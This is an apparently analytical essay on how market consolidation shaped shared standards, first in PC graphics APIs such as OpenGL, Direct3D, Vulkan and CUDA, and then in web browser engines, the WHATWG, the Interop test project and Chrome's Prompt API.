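| Date | Companies in PC graphics chips | Largest supplier's share of units | Main interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
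| January 1998 | 45 | – | Direct3D, OpenGL, Glide |
| January 1999 | 52 | ATI, 34% (1998) | Direct3D, OpenGL, Glide |
| January 2000 | 36, on a stricter count | ATI, 27% (1999) | Direct3D, OpenGL, Glide |
| 2015 | 3 | Intel, over half | Direct3D, OpenGL, Metal; Vulkan in preview |
| March 2026 | 4 | – | Direct3D 12, Vulkan, Metal |

Intel led in 2015 because it built graphics into its processors, while Nvidia led in separate graphics cards.

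Many companies made graphics chips in the early market, but a few sold most of them. In 1998, eight companies sold almost 99% of the chips, and the top five sold 81%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index was about 1,950, a level at which American authorities would now call a market highly concentrated. Most of the companies that later left therefore had few customers. In 1999, ATI, Nvidia, S3, Matrox and 3dfx held about two-thirds of the market. The top five companies' share may have been higher, because the figures group Intel with two other makers of chips with built-in graphics.

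Research costs probably drove much of the shakeout, as in Klepper's theory, because larger firms could spread them over more chips. Chips became about four times faster in 1999 alone. Glaskowsky estimated that Intel had spent more than $300 million on graphics by early 1999 and had taken in no more than $75 million. Common APIs may also have led companies to exit sooner, since buyers could switch to a faster chip and still play their existing games. If so, standards helped cause the shakeout, but there is too little data on individual companies to check this.

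New companies have since entered the wider graphics industry. SIGGRAPH's *GPU Suppliers Are Increasing While Demand May Decline* (2021) counted 11 suppliers before 2020 and eight more by the end of that year. The list covers phones as well as PCs, and includes projects that had yet to sell a chip and firms that only license designs. It also counts the Chinese company Jingjia Micro twice, under its short and full names. The PC market has changed much less. *DirectX 12 News from GDC 2026* (2026), by a former AMD programmer, names four current suppliers, of which only Qualcomm is new.

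### OpenGL, Glide and Direct3D

OpenGL was a shared standard before the PC graphics industry became crowded. Silicon Graphics (SGI), a maker of expensive workstations, introduced it in 1992 and let a board of companies, the Architecture Review Board, decide on changes. Several PC chip makers later offered their own APIs. Beyond3D names 3dfx's Glide, Rendition's Redline and S3's MeTaL. Microsoft added Direct3D to Windows in 1996.

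A game written for Glide could make good use of a 3dfx chip but needed other code to run on anyone else's. Nvidia's chips of the late 1990s relied on Direct3D and OpenGL. Nvidia sold 6.4 million chips in 1998 and 16.6 million in 1999, while 3dfx's sales fell from 5.2 million to 3.3 million. Some of Nvidia's chips went into office computers, where 3dfx hardly competed, so the figures overstate 3dfx's losses among people who played games. Even so, a company without its own API was pulling far ahead of 3dfx while dozens of chip makers remained. Glide ended with 3dfx, but that was not why so much of the market had already chosen chips that did not support it.

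Microsoft's control of Windows did not settle the matter quickly either. According to Fosner's *Fahrenheit* (1998), Microsoft had done almost everything to OpenGL short of killing it. But chip makers found it hard to sell a product that could not run GLQuake, the OpenGL version of a popular shooting game. So their engineers quietly wrote OpenGL drivers while the companies told Microsoft that they supported its plans. In late 1997, Microsoft agreed to license and support a kit for writing those drivers.

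About a week later, Microsoft and SGI announced that they would develop a new set of interfaces, called Fahrenheit, together. It had three parts:

- a scene graph, which organises the objects in a scene and works out what the chip needs to draw, due in early 1999
- extensions for very large models, such as a complete car, also due in early 1999
- a low-level API to succeed both Direct3D and OpenGL on Windows, due in 2000

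SGI and Microsoft both had reasons to cooperate. Customers were replacing SGI's $25,000 workstations with $5,000 PCs of nearly the same power, and Microsoft wanted to end the confusion that two competing APIs caused. Chip makers hated the competition because they had to support both APIs.

The project failed even though only two main parties had to agree. Tom's Hardware's *OpenGL 2.0* reports that critics accused Microsoft of lacking the will and SGI of resisting outside ideas. Microsoft also had less to lose from failure, since it could keep improving Direct3D alone. Even if the project had succeeded, the standard would not have been fully shared, because the low-level API was to run only on Windows.

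Members of OpenGL's review board wanted to offer technology for the standard while protecting their patents on it, and the resulting arguments delayed new versions. Chip makers added features as extensions, which are optional commands that may work on only some chips. Tom's Hardware describes "a dizzying array of extensions", which most software companies did not want to deal with. OpenGL still had one agreed core, but programmers who wanted the latest features had to write separate code for different makers' chips.

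Microsoft developed Direct3D with ATI and Nvidia and made the final decision when they disagreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenGL 3 & DirectX 11*. DirectX 8, the software package that included Direct3D, moved ahead of OpenGL by supporting shaders, small programs that control how a chip calculates the shape and colour of what it draws. DirectX 9 won over most game developers.

The shakeout may have helped Microsoft here, because it could design new features with two leading chip makers instead of ten. But OpenGL's board still deadlocked, even though most of its members also made products for DirectX. Unlike the board, Microsoft had the power to end an argument. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a neutral participant with that power can improve a standards committee. Microsoft was fairly neutral between ATI and Nvidia, though not between Windows and other operating systems.

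The board handed OpenGL to the Khronos Group, an industry consortium, in 2006. By then the shakeout had removed most of the PC chip makers, but OpenGL did not recover its lead. Khronos was due to present a major revision in 2008, but Tom's Hardware found the result so disappointing that it declared the contest with DirectX over.

Microsoft's decisions therefore explain the end of the chip makers' own APIs better than the exits do. Proprietary APIs also survived, since Direct3D is a de facto standard that rival chip makers all implement but Microsoft can change alone. A Windows PC owner could replace an ATI card with an Nvidia one and keep the same games, but could not keep them after moving to a Mac. Microsoft gained from both, because competition between interchangeable chips made PCs cheaper and faster, and the games gave people a reason to stay with Windows. Compatibility in one layer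 of an industry can thus strengthen a firm that controls the layer next to it.

### Mantle, Metal, Direct3D 12 and Vulkan

The next generation of APIs appeared when few PC graphics chip makers were left. Older APIs hid much of the chip's work from the programmer, so the driver had to predict what a game would do next, which took up processor time. Oxide Games' *The Next Generation of Graphics APIs* calls the old designs fragile and says the hardware had outgrown them. The new APIs let a program manage memory and schedule work itself.

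AMD introduced the first of them, Mantle, in 2013 with the game developer DICE. Apple shipped Metal with its iOS 8 phone software in 2014, and Microsoft released Direct3D 12 with Windows 10 in 2015. Smith (2015), in *Next Generation OpenGL Becomes Vulkan*, reports that Khronos invited companies to join its own project in August 2014 and gave more details in March 2015, when it named the API Vulkan. The first full version came out in February 2016, after 18 months, which LWN calls fairly fast.

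Khronos confirmed to PC Perspective (2015) that AMD had contributed Mantle and that this had "definitely helped us get rolling quickly". The working group then changed the design so that it would run on many kinds of chip. Mantle's influence on Apple's and Microsoft's APIs is less certain. Jon Peddie Research credits it with showing both companies the way. But an engineer at the game-engine company Unity recalls, in *Random Thoughts on New Explicit Graphics APIs* (2015), that Metal basically worked in Unity's software in about March 2014. That was only months after AMD announced Mantle, so Apple had probably begun its design independently.

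AMD's decision to stop developing Mantle in 2015 is a useful test of whether consolidation had given chip makers the power to set APIs again. AMD was one of only three suppliers of PC graphics chips and had released a working product before its competitors, but it still gave up within two years. Nvidia might have done better, since it sold many more graphics cards. Giving the design away also made sense for AMD, because a smaller firm usually gains the most from compatibility, as in Chen and colleagues' model.

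Vulkan shows that a large committee can work quickly under the right conditions. Khronos had many members, including makers of phone chips, and OpenGL's board had spent years in disputes. But Vulkan's designers started from an API that had already run complete games, and they had no existing Vulkan programs to support. Software companies also wanted Vulkan. Griffais and McDonald's slides for the 2015 launch list speakers from Valve, Oxide Games, Epic Games and Unity.

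The industry's three interfaces are divided by operating system. Apple's devices use Metal, Windows has Direct3D 12, and Vulkan runs on Windows, Linux and Android. The same slides describe a consensus on low-level designs, so technical disagreement does not explain the split. The chip makers did not divide into three camps either, as AMD, Intel and Nvidia all supported both Direct3D 12 and Vulkan. Apple and Microsoft could each add features without waiting for a committee, and neither wanted to depend on the other.

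Timing is a partial alternative explanation, because Apple shipped Metal before Vulkan existed and had no modern shared standard to adopt. That explains why Apple started its own project, but not why it still offered no Vulkan drivers a decade later. The chip market as a whole was also less consolidated than the PC market, because several other companies designed graphics processors for phones. Vulkan had to suit all of them, whereas Apple chose the hardware for its own products.

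Having several APIs creates extra work for developers, but most can manage it. Khronos' *2026 Real-Time Shading Ecosystem Survey Report* (2026) asked 400 developers how much effort they spend adapting shaders for different platforms, APIs or tools. About 74% chose an answer above "almost none", although Khronos' summary gives 64%. Only 10% said the work took significant effort or was one of their largest engineering costs. Khronos recruited respondents through social media and its own online communities, and 77% of them used Vulkan, so the sample probably underrepresents developers who work only with Microsoft's or Apple's tools.

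Many studios avoid most of this work by licensing a game engine, whose makers support each API once for all their customers. Translation tools also reduce the work, as gateways did with networking protocols. But developers who can translate easily have less reason to demand a single API.

### How far control has moved

Microsoft's position gives it practical power over chip makers. In Direct3D 12, a game's commands pass through Microsoft's software before reaching the chip maker's driver, whereas a Vulkan driver implements the API directly. *DirectX 12 News from GDC 2026* describes one effect. Developers label groups of drawing commands to make faults easier to find, but Microsoft's software did not pass these labels to the driver, so AMD had to give developers a separate way to send them to its tools. In March 2026, Microsoft announced that it would start passing the labels to the driver.

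But chip makers still develop many of the features that Microsoft later adopts. *Microsoft's DirectX Raytracing Trick Could Slash VRAM Use By Up To 90%* (Killian, 2026) reports that Microsoft is bringing Nvidia's Mega Geometry, a technique for ray tracing (drawing by following the paths of light), to DirectX. A chip maker that gets its design into the common API can have working hardware ready before its rivals.

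A feature can be part of the common API without every chip supporting it equally. Microsoft's *Announcing Shader Model 6.9 Retail and New D3D12 Improvements* (2026) describes a command that sorts rays so that the chip can process similar ones together. Intel's latest cards and Nvidia's newer ones sort the rays, but AMD's latest cards accept the command without sorting them. Another feature in the same release speeds up the drawing of partly transparent surfaces such as leaves, but Microsoft lists only Nvidia hardware as supporting it.

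That release also included a preview of a system that lets chip makers offer their own experimental extensions inside Direct3D. Microsoft presents it as a way to test features before adding them to the common API. OpenGL's extensions served a similar purpose and fragmented it, so whether Direct3D fragments too may depend on how quickly Microsoft adds successful extensions to the common API.

Control has therefore moved only partly to the owners of operating systems. They decide which features become common and when, but depend on chip makers for many of the ideas and all of the hardware. An owner also doesn't always want its own API. Google, for example, built Vulkan into Android. Android runs on phones from many manufacturers, so Google had good reason to want an API that several chip makers already supported.

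Chip makers may refuse to support a shared tool that a rival owns. Nvidia's Streamline gives developers a common way to add features to DirectX 12 games, but other chip makers did not join, which *DirectX 12 News from GDC 2026* attributes to Nvidia's ownership. By contrast, Khronos announced in *Shader Productivity through Open Source Collaboration* (2024) that Slang, a shader language Nvidia had hosted since 2017, was moving to Khronos so that all companies would have an equal chance to influence it. In the 2026 survey, 34% of respondents used Slang, though the survey was also shared on Slang's own discussion server.

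### General computing on the same chips

Graphics chips can also run scientific simulations, AI models and other programs that repeat the same calculation many times. Nvidia released CUDA, its system for writing such programs, in 2007. Apple proposed a shared alternative, OpenCL, which Khronos published at the end of 2008. Both AMD and Nvidia supported it, but CUDA remained the leading choice.

The three main PC chip makers share APIs for graphics but promote separate systems for general computing: CUDA from Nvidia, ROCm from AMD and oneAPI from Intel. OneAPI builds partly on SYCL, another Khronos standard. Because the same three companies are involved in both areas, the number of companies cannot explain why they share APIs in one and not the other.

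One likely cause is that the buyers differ. A game studio sells to millions of people and cannot choose their graphics cards, so it needs an API that works on all of them. A laboratory or data centre often chooses its chips and software together and can buy the chips its programs need, so it has less reason to insist on a shared API, at least until it wants to change supplier.

The owners of operating systems also had less influence over general computing. Much of this work runs on servers using Linux, which no single company controls the way Microsoft controls Windows, so Nvidia could supply the programming tools, driver and chip itself. Apple could have promoted OpenCL on its own computers, but in 2018 it told developers to move to Metal.

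Nvidia's size and head start also matter. Its lead over AMD and Intel has been larger in general-purpose GPU computing than in PC graphics. In economic models of compatibility, a firm with a large and lasting lead gains little from being compatible with its rivals, and Nvidia could support OpenCL while putting most of its effort into CUDA. AMD could make switching easier without Nvidia's permission, and it modelled ROCm's programming interface closely on CUDA's. But it then had to keep following a design that Nvidia could change at any time.

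CUDA may also have won because it was better. In the 2026 Khronos survey, developers who wanted more capable shader languages cited CUDA as the benchmark. About 10% of respondents used CUDA and 6% used OpenCL, but most respondents worked on games, so these figures are weak evidence about data centres. Quality is also partly a result of success, since a company with more customers can spend more on its tools. Separating these causes would require a comparable market in which the leading chip maker had a weaker product or faced a strong operating-system owner.

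Nvidia, AMD and Intel all build circuits that speed up matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI models, but for years programmers could use them mainly through the makers' separate computing systems. On 2 December 2026, Microsoft announced a common way to use these circuits from Direct3D shaders (Coken, 2026, *LinAlg Matrix and Shader Model 6.10 are now generally available*). The interface lets a game run a small AI model on different makers' chips, but it does not replace CUDA for large computing jobs.

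### WebGPU and SPIR-V

WebGPU is a shared API that lets web pages use the graphics chip for drawing and general computing. TechSpot dates its initial design to 2017. Chrome and Edge have supported it on Windows and Macs since 2023. It reached Safari and the Windows version of Firefox in 2025, followed by Firefox on Macs with Apple's own chips, so all the major browsers now support it on at least some devices. Chrome added Linux support only in January 2026, and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, lists that support only for Intel graphics from Gen12 onwards.

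Firefox translates WebGPU commands into Direct3D 12, Metal, Vulkan or OpenGL, depending on the computer, according to It's FOSS. A developer can therefore write one program for several operating systems although their APIs remain incompatible, and browser makers did not have to persuade Apple and Microsoft to give up their own APIs. However, WebGPU can use only features that browser makers have agreed to include, and new ones may reach Metal or Direct3D first.

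Shader formats are also converging. Developers usually write a shader in a language such as Microsoft's HLSL and convert it into an intermediate format before shipping it. The driver then translates the intermediate format into instructions for the user's chip, so the same shader can run on chips released later. Direct3D 12 uses Microsoft's own intermediate format, DXIL. Vulkan uses SPIR-V, which Khronos developed for several of its standards, including OpenCL.

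Microsoft announced in *DirectX Adopting SPIR-V as the Interchange Format of the Future* (September 2024) that Direct3D 12 would accept SPIR-V once Shader Model 7, a new version of its shader specifications, was ready. Microsoft expected the change to take several years and promised tools to translate between SPIR-V and its existing format. It said a shared format would spare chip makers from doing the same basic work twice.

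Microsoft gives up little control with this decision. A game that ships its shaders in SPIR-V would still call Direct3D for everything else, so it would still need Windows or software that imitates it. Microsoft could share a costly part of the system while keeping the part that ties games to its platform. A dominant firm may therefore accept compatibility more readily in some layers than in others, and a model with a single decision about compatibility leaves out this possibility.

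Microsoft has committed to the shared format, but more than two years later Direct3D has yet to adopt it. On 2 December 2026, Microsoft released Shader Model 6.10, not 7. It is using the open-source compiler project LLVM for its new shader tools, and LLVM's *User Guide for the DirectX Target* still lists DXIL as the only output format for DirectX.

Microsoft is also opening HLSL itself to other companies. Its *Standardizing HLSL* (2026) announced a committee at the standards body Ecma International in which they will have an equal voice in the language's future. The committee plans public, royalty-free specifications and tests to check that different companies' tools handle shaders the same way. According to Ecma International, the committee's chair and vice-chair both work for Microsoft. Equal votes would limit Microsoft's formal control over the specification, but Microsoft would still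 decide when Direct3D supports each new feature.

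## Web standards and the browser makers

Web pages use HTML to structure their content, CSS to control its appearance, and JavaScript to respond to users. A browser's engine turns this code into what appears on the screen. If two engines treat the same code differently, a page that works in one browser may break in the other. Like game developers, who need a common graphics API, website developers need a shared standard because they cannot choose what their audience uses.

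The browser market has consolidated twice. In the early 2000s, Microsoft's Internet Explorer won nearly all users. Microsoft then took five years to release another version, and the browser fell years behind the published standards. Between 2013 and 2020, Opera and Microsoft replaced their own engines with Google's, which left three engines in wide use. Today's engines, by contrast, have grown more alike, at least in the features their makers agree on.

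### Internet Explorer at its peak

By the late 1990s, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body with hundreds of members, had published specifications for HTML and CSS. Netscape and Microsoft, the leading browser makers, also added features of their own. In 1997, both released browsers that could move or change parts of a page after it had loaded, but developers had to write separate code for each. Two strong rivals in a growing market therefore chose partial incompatibility, perhaps because each expected to win. This fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' model.

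Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away and included it with Windows. In March 1999, WebSideStory, a company that measured web traffic, put Internet Explorer at 66.9% of use and Netscape at 31.2%. Internet Explorer rose from 87% in August 2001 to 96% a year later, while Netscape fell from 13% to 3.4% (Bekker, *WebSideStory*, 2002). BetaNews' *IE 6 Adoption Soars, Netscape Use Plummets* (2002) links part of Netscape's decline to the popularity of Internet Explorer 6, so Microsoft was still winning users with new versions of its browser shortly before it stopped releasing them.

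Microsoft released version 6 in August 2001 and version 7 in October 2006. A later update to Alertbox (1999), Jakob Nielsen's column on web design, put version 6 at 58% of the market by February 2003, so developers had to design for its faults:

| Feature | Published | What Internet Explorer 6 did | First version to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly transparent PNG images | 1996 | Filled the transparent areas with a solid colour | 7 (2006) |
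| Menus that stay in place as the page scrolls | 1998 | Let the menu scroll away | 7 (2006) |
| Minimum and maximum widths | 1998 | Ignored them | 7 (2006) |
| Text that a style sheet adds to a page | 1998 | Left it out | 8 (2009) |
| XHTML pages sent as XML | 2000 | Offered to download the page instead of showing it | 9 (2011) |

Version 6 did fix one well-known error. Under CSS, a box 200 pixels wide with 20 pixels of padding on each side takes up 240 pixels. Version 5.5 included the padding in the 200, which broke layouts that worked in other browsers. Version 6 followed the specification on pages that began with a line declaring that they used the standard. On other pages it kept the old calculation because existing sites relied on it, so even a company with nearly the whole market could not simply correct the error everywhere.

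The W3C had agreed on these features before Internet Explorer reached its peak, so the failure was in adoption. Microsoft had little reason to spend money on a browser that already dominated the market, and better web pages might have replaced some Windows programs. In May 2003, it said it would stop releasing Internet Explorer separately from Windows. But Microsoft was moving many engineers to security work, and its next version of Windows was running late. Those problems could explain some of the delay even if Microsoft had no wish to hold the web back.

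### A revival led by small rivals

Netscape had published its browser's source code in 1998, and Mozilla, the open-source project that grew out of it, later made Firefox. Internet Explorer's share began to fall shortly before Firefox was finished. eWeek's *Internet Explorer Dips in Popularity* reports a drop from 95.73% to 94.73% between 4 June and 6 July 2004, the first drop WebSideStory had seen. Mozilla released Firefox 1.0 on 9 November. Later that month, Redmond Channel Partner's *IE's Market Share Falls Below 90 Percent* (2004) put Internet Explorer's share at 88.9%, down from 93.9% in May, and that of Mozilla's browsers at 7.35%.

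WebSideStory's chief executive suggested in Redmond Channel Partner's *IE Usage Falls Below 90 Percent in Both Major Surveys* (2005) that security worries might also be affecting browser choice. Microsoft announced Internet Explorer 7 in February 2005, three months after the release of Firefox 1.0. The timing suggests that losing a few percentage points to a rival did more to restart Internet Explorer's development than years of complaints from developers.

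In 2004, Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) to write a new version of HTML. *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (Tsai, 2019) quotes ZDNet's explanation that the group was a response to the W3C's slow pace and its plan to move to XHTML. XHTML was a stricter language in which a single mistake could stop a page from displaying. Much of the existing web was full of mistakes, and each browser guessed in its own way what the author meant. WHATWG kept HTML and specified exactly how browser engines should handle faulty code, so that they would all show old pages the same way.

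The W3C adopted WHATWG's draft as its starting point in 2007 and published HTML5 as a finished standard in October 2014. By then, browsers had supported much of it for years. Internet Explorer 9, for example, could play HTML5 video in 2011. Apple's iPhone, launched in 2007, probably contributed to this, along with competition. It ran neither Internet Explorer nor Adobe's Flash, which many sites used for video and animation, so developers who wanted to reach its users had to follow the standards more closely.

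HTML5 partly supports the idea that fewer parties agree more easily, since three companies started a text that a much larger organisation had declined to write. But the group was small because the three had chosen to work together, not because a shakeout had removed everyone else. They also agreed without Microsoft, the dominant firm. As in Malueg and Schwartz's model, smaller firms could improve their position by staying compatible with one another. They also copied useful features of Internet Explorer without needing Microsoft's permission, including the one that lets a page fetch new data without reloading.

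Browser makers later gained formal control of the text of the standards as well. Cimpanu (2019), in *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*, describes an April 2018 dispute over version 4.1 of the DOM, the model through which JavaScript reads and changes a page. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, by then the four members of WHATWG, all opposed the W3C's version, and none of them put it in their browsers. It did not move forward, although the W3C had hundreds of other members.

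On 28 May 2019, *W3C and WHATWG to work together to advance the open Web platform* (Mercier, 2019) announced a settlement under which the two organizations would jointly develop one version of HTML and the DOM in WHATWG's repositories. The W3C now directs readers to WHATWG's text as the current HTML standard. The W3C's other members had been able to vote on a specification, but only four companies could deliver it to most of the world's users.

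### From four engines to three

At the start of 2013, four browser engines were in wide use: Microsoft's Trident, Mozilla's Gecko, Opera's Presto, and WebKit, which Apple and Google shared. In February, Opera announced that it would drop Presto and build on Chromium, Chrome's open-source code. Google split from WebKit in April to develop its own version, Blink, which Opera also adopted. Microsoft announced in December 2018 that its Edge browser would move to Chromium too, and it released the new version in January 2020, leaving Blink, WebKit and Gecko as the main engines.

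| Date | Engines in wide use | Largest browser's share | State of the shared standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | 2 | Internet Explorer, 67% | CSS 2 published but only partly implemented |
| August 2002 | 1 | Internet Explorer, 96% | Little progress in Internet Explorer until 2006 |
| 2012 | 4 | Chrome, about a third | HTML5 still a draft, but partly in use |
| 2022 | 3 | Chrome, about 65% | WHATWG maintains HTML; Interop project begins |

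Winaero's *Microsoft, Google, Mozilla and Apple are improving their browser compliance* is the source of the 2022 share. In early 2025, the traffic-measurement firm StatCounter put Chrome at about two-thirds, Safari at about 18%, Edge at about 5% and Firefox at under 3%. These firms count use in different ways, so small differences between dates mean little.

De facto standards helped bring about the second consolidation, because websites' dependence on one family of engines pushed rival engines out. So many mobile sites used features that worked only in WebKit that Opera began imitating some of them in 2012, the year before it gave up Presto. Microsoft said that moving to Chromium would make websites work better for its customers. Both companies had been paying to maintain engines in which developers often did not test their sites. The remaining makers' good record on compatibility is therefore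 partly a result of losing the ones that struggled to keep up.

### One set of tests for every browser

Browser makers now check much of their work with a shared, automated test suite called web-platform-tests. Each test is a small piece of code with a known correct result. For example, a test might make a box half as tall as the window and then measure it. The makers add tests to the suite and copy new ones into their own systems. According to Mozilla's *Sync PR 58888*, even a Google engineer's tests for a feature that Mozilla opposes were copied into Firefox's code.

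The yearly Interop project uses these tests to close gaps between browsers. It grew out of a 2019 survey in which differences between browsers were among developers' main frustrations (Pieters, 2022, *Bocoup and Interop 2022*). Google then organised Compat 2021, which concentrated on five areas. HTTP Archive (2022) reports that every engine's score in those areas rose from 65–70% to over 90%. Interop took over in 2022. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the software consultancies Igalia and Bocoup have taken part.

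In the first year, web.dev's *Interop 2022* (2022) gave each browser its own score. Since then, the main measure has been the percentage of tests that every participating browser passes:

| Year | Score at the start | Latest or final score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71–74% | 89–94% | Each browser separately |
| 2023 | 48% | 95% | Tests that all browsers pass |
| 2024 | 46% | – | Tests that all browsers pass |
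| 2025 | 29% | 97% | Tests that all browsers pass |
| 2026 | 39% | 89% by late August | Tests that all browsers pass |

The 2023 figures come from WebKit's *The web just gets better with Interop 2024*. They somewhat overstate the year's progress because they compare released browsers at the start of the year with test versions at the end. WebKit's *The success of Interop 2024* gives the starting score for 2024, and WebKit's *Interop 2025* gives both scores for 2025. The 2026 figures come from Igalia's *Tell the Interop team what web features you want to see made better* (2026). The score drops each January because the group picks new areas in which browsers still differ. It therefore measures how fast the makers fix the problems they have chosen, not how much of the web works in every browser.

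Browser makers can fix gaps in their support for standards quickly. Mozilla's *Interop 2022* (2023) describes new units for sizing parts of a page to fit the screen. No browser passed the tests for these units at the start of 2022, but all of them passed every test by the end of the year, which Mozilla says almost never happens with web features. By contrast, Internet Explorer users waited eight years for support for minimum widths.

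In Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026), Jake Archibald writes that in two areas of the 2025 project, a browser could score well on the tests and still behave differently from other browsers. Some tests were missing, and others contradicted the specification, usually because they were written to match one browser. Mozilla delayed the features in Firefox while it reported the problems, and the specifications and tests improved. If Mozilla had copied the other browser's behaviour, Firefox would have scored just as well, but one company's mistakes would have become part of the standard.

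The group also avoids its hardest disagreements. According to web.dev's *Make your proposals for Interop 2026*, a proposed feature should have a stable specification, good tests and no outstanding objection from a browser maker. For 2026, the group received over 150 proposals and accepted 33. Microsoft (2026) said it would keep pushing for "fewer behind-closed-doors blockers" in the selection. The project leaves out features that one maker firmly opposes, so they don't lower the score.

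### What having fewer engines changed

The combined score is easier to raise with three engines than with more. If each of the three fails a different 1% of the tests, all three pass 97%, which matches the 2025 result, when each browser scored 99%. With five engines, the same failure rate would give 95%. Fewer teams also have to implement each feature, and engineers at Microsoft and Google can now fix a fault in Blink for both companies at once.

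But these advantages are modest, and they do not show that agreement required a shakeout. Browser makers developed most of HTML5 while there were four engines. The Interop project began two years after Microsoft's move, but it also followed a survey of frustrated developers and years of work on automated testing. Those efforts could have produced much the same project if Microsoft had kept its old engine.

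The case against consolidation is that Google can release a feature to most of the world's users and leave other browser makers to follow. Microsoft wrote that many of the areas in the 2025 project appeared in Chromium before they became standards. Apple and Mozilla did most of the catching up that year. Safari rose from 43% to 99% and Firefox from 46% to 99%, whereas Chrome and Edge started at about 80%. But Chrome is not always ahead. In March 2022, Chrome and Edge both scored 71%, slightly below Safari and Firefox.

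Google's rivals may also adopt a feature because it is good, not because Google has the power to impose it. If they reviewed the feature, changed it where necessary and then adopted it, the result is a shared standard even though Google proposed it. Features that rivals opposed are a better test of Google's power.

### A feature that Chrome released alone

The Prompt API lets a web page send requests to an AI model that the browser provides, usually on the user's own computer. Chrome uses a Google model, while Microsoft has tested a version that uses its own model, so the same page can get different answers in different browsers. The 2025 review *Prompt API*, by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, objected to this lack of a common baseline. Parts of the review were wrong, and the group apologised and reopened it after the API's designer listed the errors. But the group was right that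 the API's documentation disclaimed any guarantee of interoperability between browsers.

On 1 April 2026, Bogadi asked Chromium's reviewers to approve the API's release (*Intent to Ship*, 2026). Bogadi reported that Mozilla opposed the API and that Apple's WebKit team had not taken a position. Three reviewers approved the request within eight days. One of them, Google's Rick Byers, wrote that some risk to interoperability seemed unavoidable and that developers wanted the feature.

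In the dispute that followed, as CyberInsider reports it, Archibald argued for Mozilla that developers would adjust their requests to suit one model's quirks, so a rival browser with a better model could still get worse results on existing sites. WebKit's Maciej Stachowiak raised a similar concern. Mozilla also objected that developers had to accept Google's rules on how they used the model, some of which went beyond what the law requires. Byers replied that people might move to closed apps if the web could not support such features, and that Chrome could deliberately change its behaviour if sites came to depend on one model's quirks.

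Microsoft then objected, even though Edge shares Chrome's engine. On 30 April, Alex Russell of the Edge team wrote that updates to the model could break sites, and that he had missed the approvals. A few days later, he said Edge would switch the API off for now but continue a public trial. Chrome had already begun releasing the feature to users. On 22 May, Chromium's reviewers agreed that there was "significant cause for concern". They asked Chrome's developers for a public set of tests of model performance, an open-source version of similar quality and a willingness to make changes that could break existing sites.

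So Google could release the feature without the other engine makers, and Chromium's reviewers asked for stronger safeguards only after it had done so. But Google has not yet made the feature a standard. MDN's developer reference page *Prompt API* says that two browser makers oppose the specification, and Ott, in *Lazy and Prompt*, calls it "a Chrome feature wearing the costume of a web standard". For other browsers, Google provided code that imitates the API. According to Chrome for Developers' *An experimental polyfill for the Prompt API* (2026), this code can use a cloud service, which the developer may have to pay for, or download a model that other sites cannot share. If many sites come to rely on Chrome's free version, rivals could face the kind of pressure that pushed Opera to give up its own engine.

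The case also shows the limits of a shared test suite. In one manual check, Chrome passed 90 of the 95 tests that applied to the parts of the API due for release. Those tests mainly check that the API's commands work, not whether a page gets equally useful answers from different models, so two browsers could pass every test and a site might still work well in only one of them.

### A feature that Google withdrew

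In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website request signed proof that a visitor was using a genuine browser and an unmodified device. They presented it as a way to detect bots and fraud. Critics feared that sites would use it to turn away unfamiliar browsers, new operating systems or people who blocked ads. Mozilla and the makers of Brave and Vivaldi, two browsers built on Chromium, publicly opposed it. Google dropped the proposal that November and turned to a narrower version for web content inside Android apps.

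Google's withdrawal of Web Environment Integrity shows that Chrome's share does not let it impose anything it likes. But Mozilla's objection probably did not decide the outcome, since the same objection did not stop the Prompt API three years later. Web Environment Integrity caused much wider public anger, and it needed many websites to adopt a system that their own visitors disliked. A site can add the Prompt API as an extra without affecting other visitors.

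Google has also held features back by declining to support them. It removed Chrome's experimental support for JPEG XL, an image format, in early 2023, citing too little interest. Apple added the format to Safari later that year, but most sites had little reason to use images that most visitors could not see. By early 2026, Chrome and Firefox were both experimenting with a safer decoder that Google researchers were building at Mozilla's request. The Interop group had also begun to examine how to test the format. That work may bring it into the shared standard, several years late.

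### Why Chrome did not become another Internet Explorer

Google and Microsoft had different reasons to own a browser. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it on web searches, so it gains when people do more on the web. Microsoft earned its money from Windows and Office, and more capable websites threatened both. Google's incentive explains why it kept developing its browser after it took the lead, but not why it worked to make rival browsers compatible, since a web that worked best in Chrome could have brought in advertising money too.

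Anyone may also copy Google's Chromium code, change it and release the result, as Microsoft did when it left the Prompt API out of Edge. Nobody outside Microsoft could improve Internet Explorer's engine in this way when Netscape declined. Blink itself began as a copy of WebKit, which Apple had developed from an older open-source engine called KHTML. The threat of a copy limits Google somewhat, but keeping a heavily modified version up to date is expensive. The companies that build on Chromium mostly accept Google's decisions and change the few that matter most to them. In July 2026, the Microsoft engineer Paveza pointed out that Microsoft and Google were separate organisations even though both contribute to Blink, and appeared to accept that others might not treat them as fully independent.

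Apple has protected a second engine more directly. It has long required iPhone browsers, including Chrome, to use WebKit. A website that relies on a Blink feature missing from WebKit therefore loses its iPhone visitors, who are too numerous for most companies to ignore. Netscape had no such protected group of users in 2001. Apple's requirement is probably the strongest reason that developers still test in more than one engine, though iPhone owners did not choose it.

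The same restriction gives Apple some of the power that Microsoft used to have. Open Web Advocacy's *A competitive web. A stronger Europe*, a campaign letter from late 2026, argues that Apple limits what websites can do on the iPhone to protect its App Store. The European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other browser engines since March 2024. According to the letter, Apple's technical and legal conditions have so far prevented every browser maker from moving its European users off WebKit. The campaigners have an interest in stronger enforcement, and Safari's progress in the Interop project is evidence that Apple has not neglected its browser as Microsoft once did. But Apple can keep features out of that project, so the scores cannot show whether it holds back features that would help websites compete with apps.

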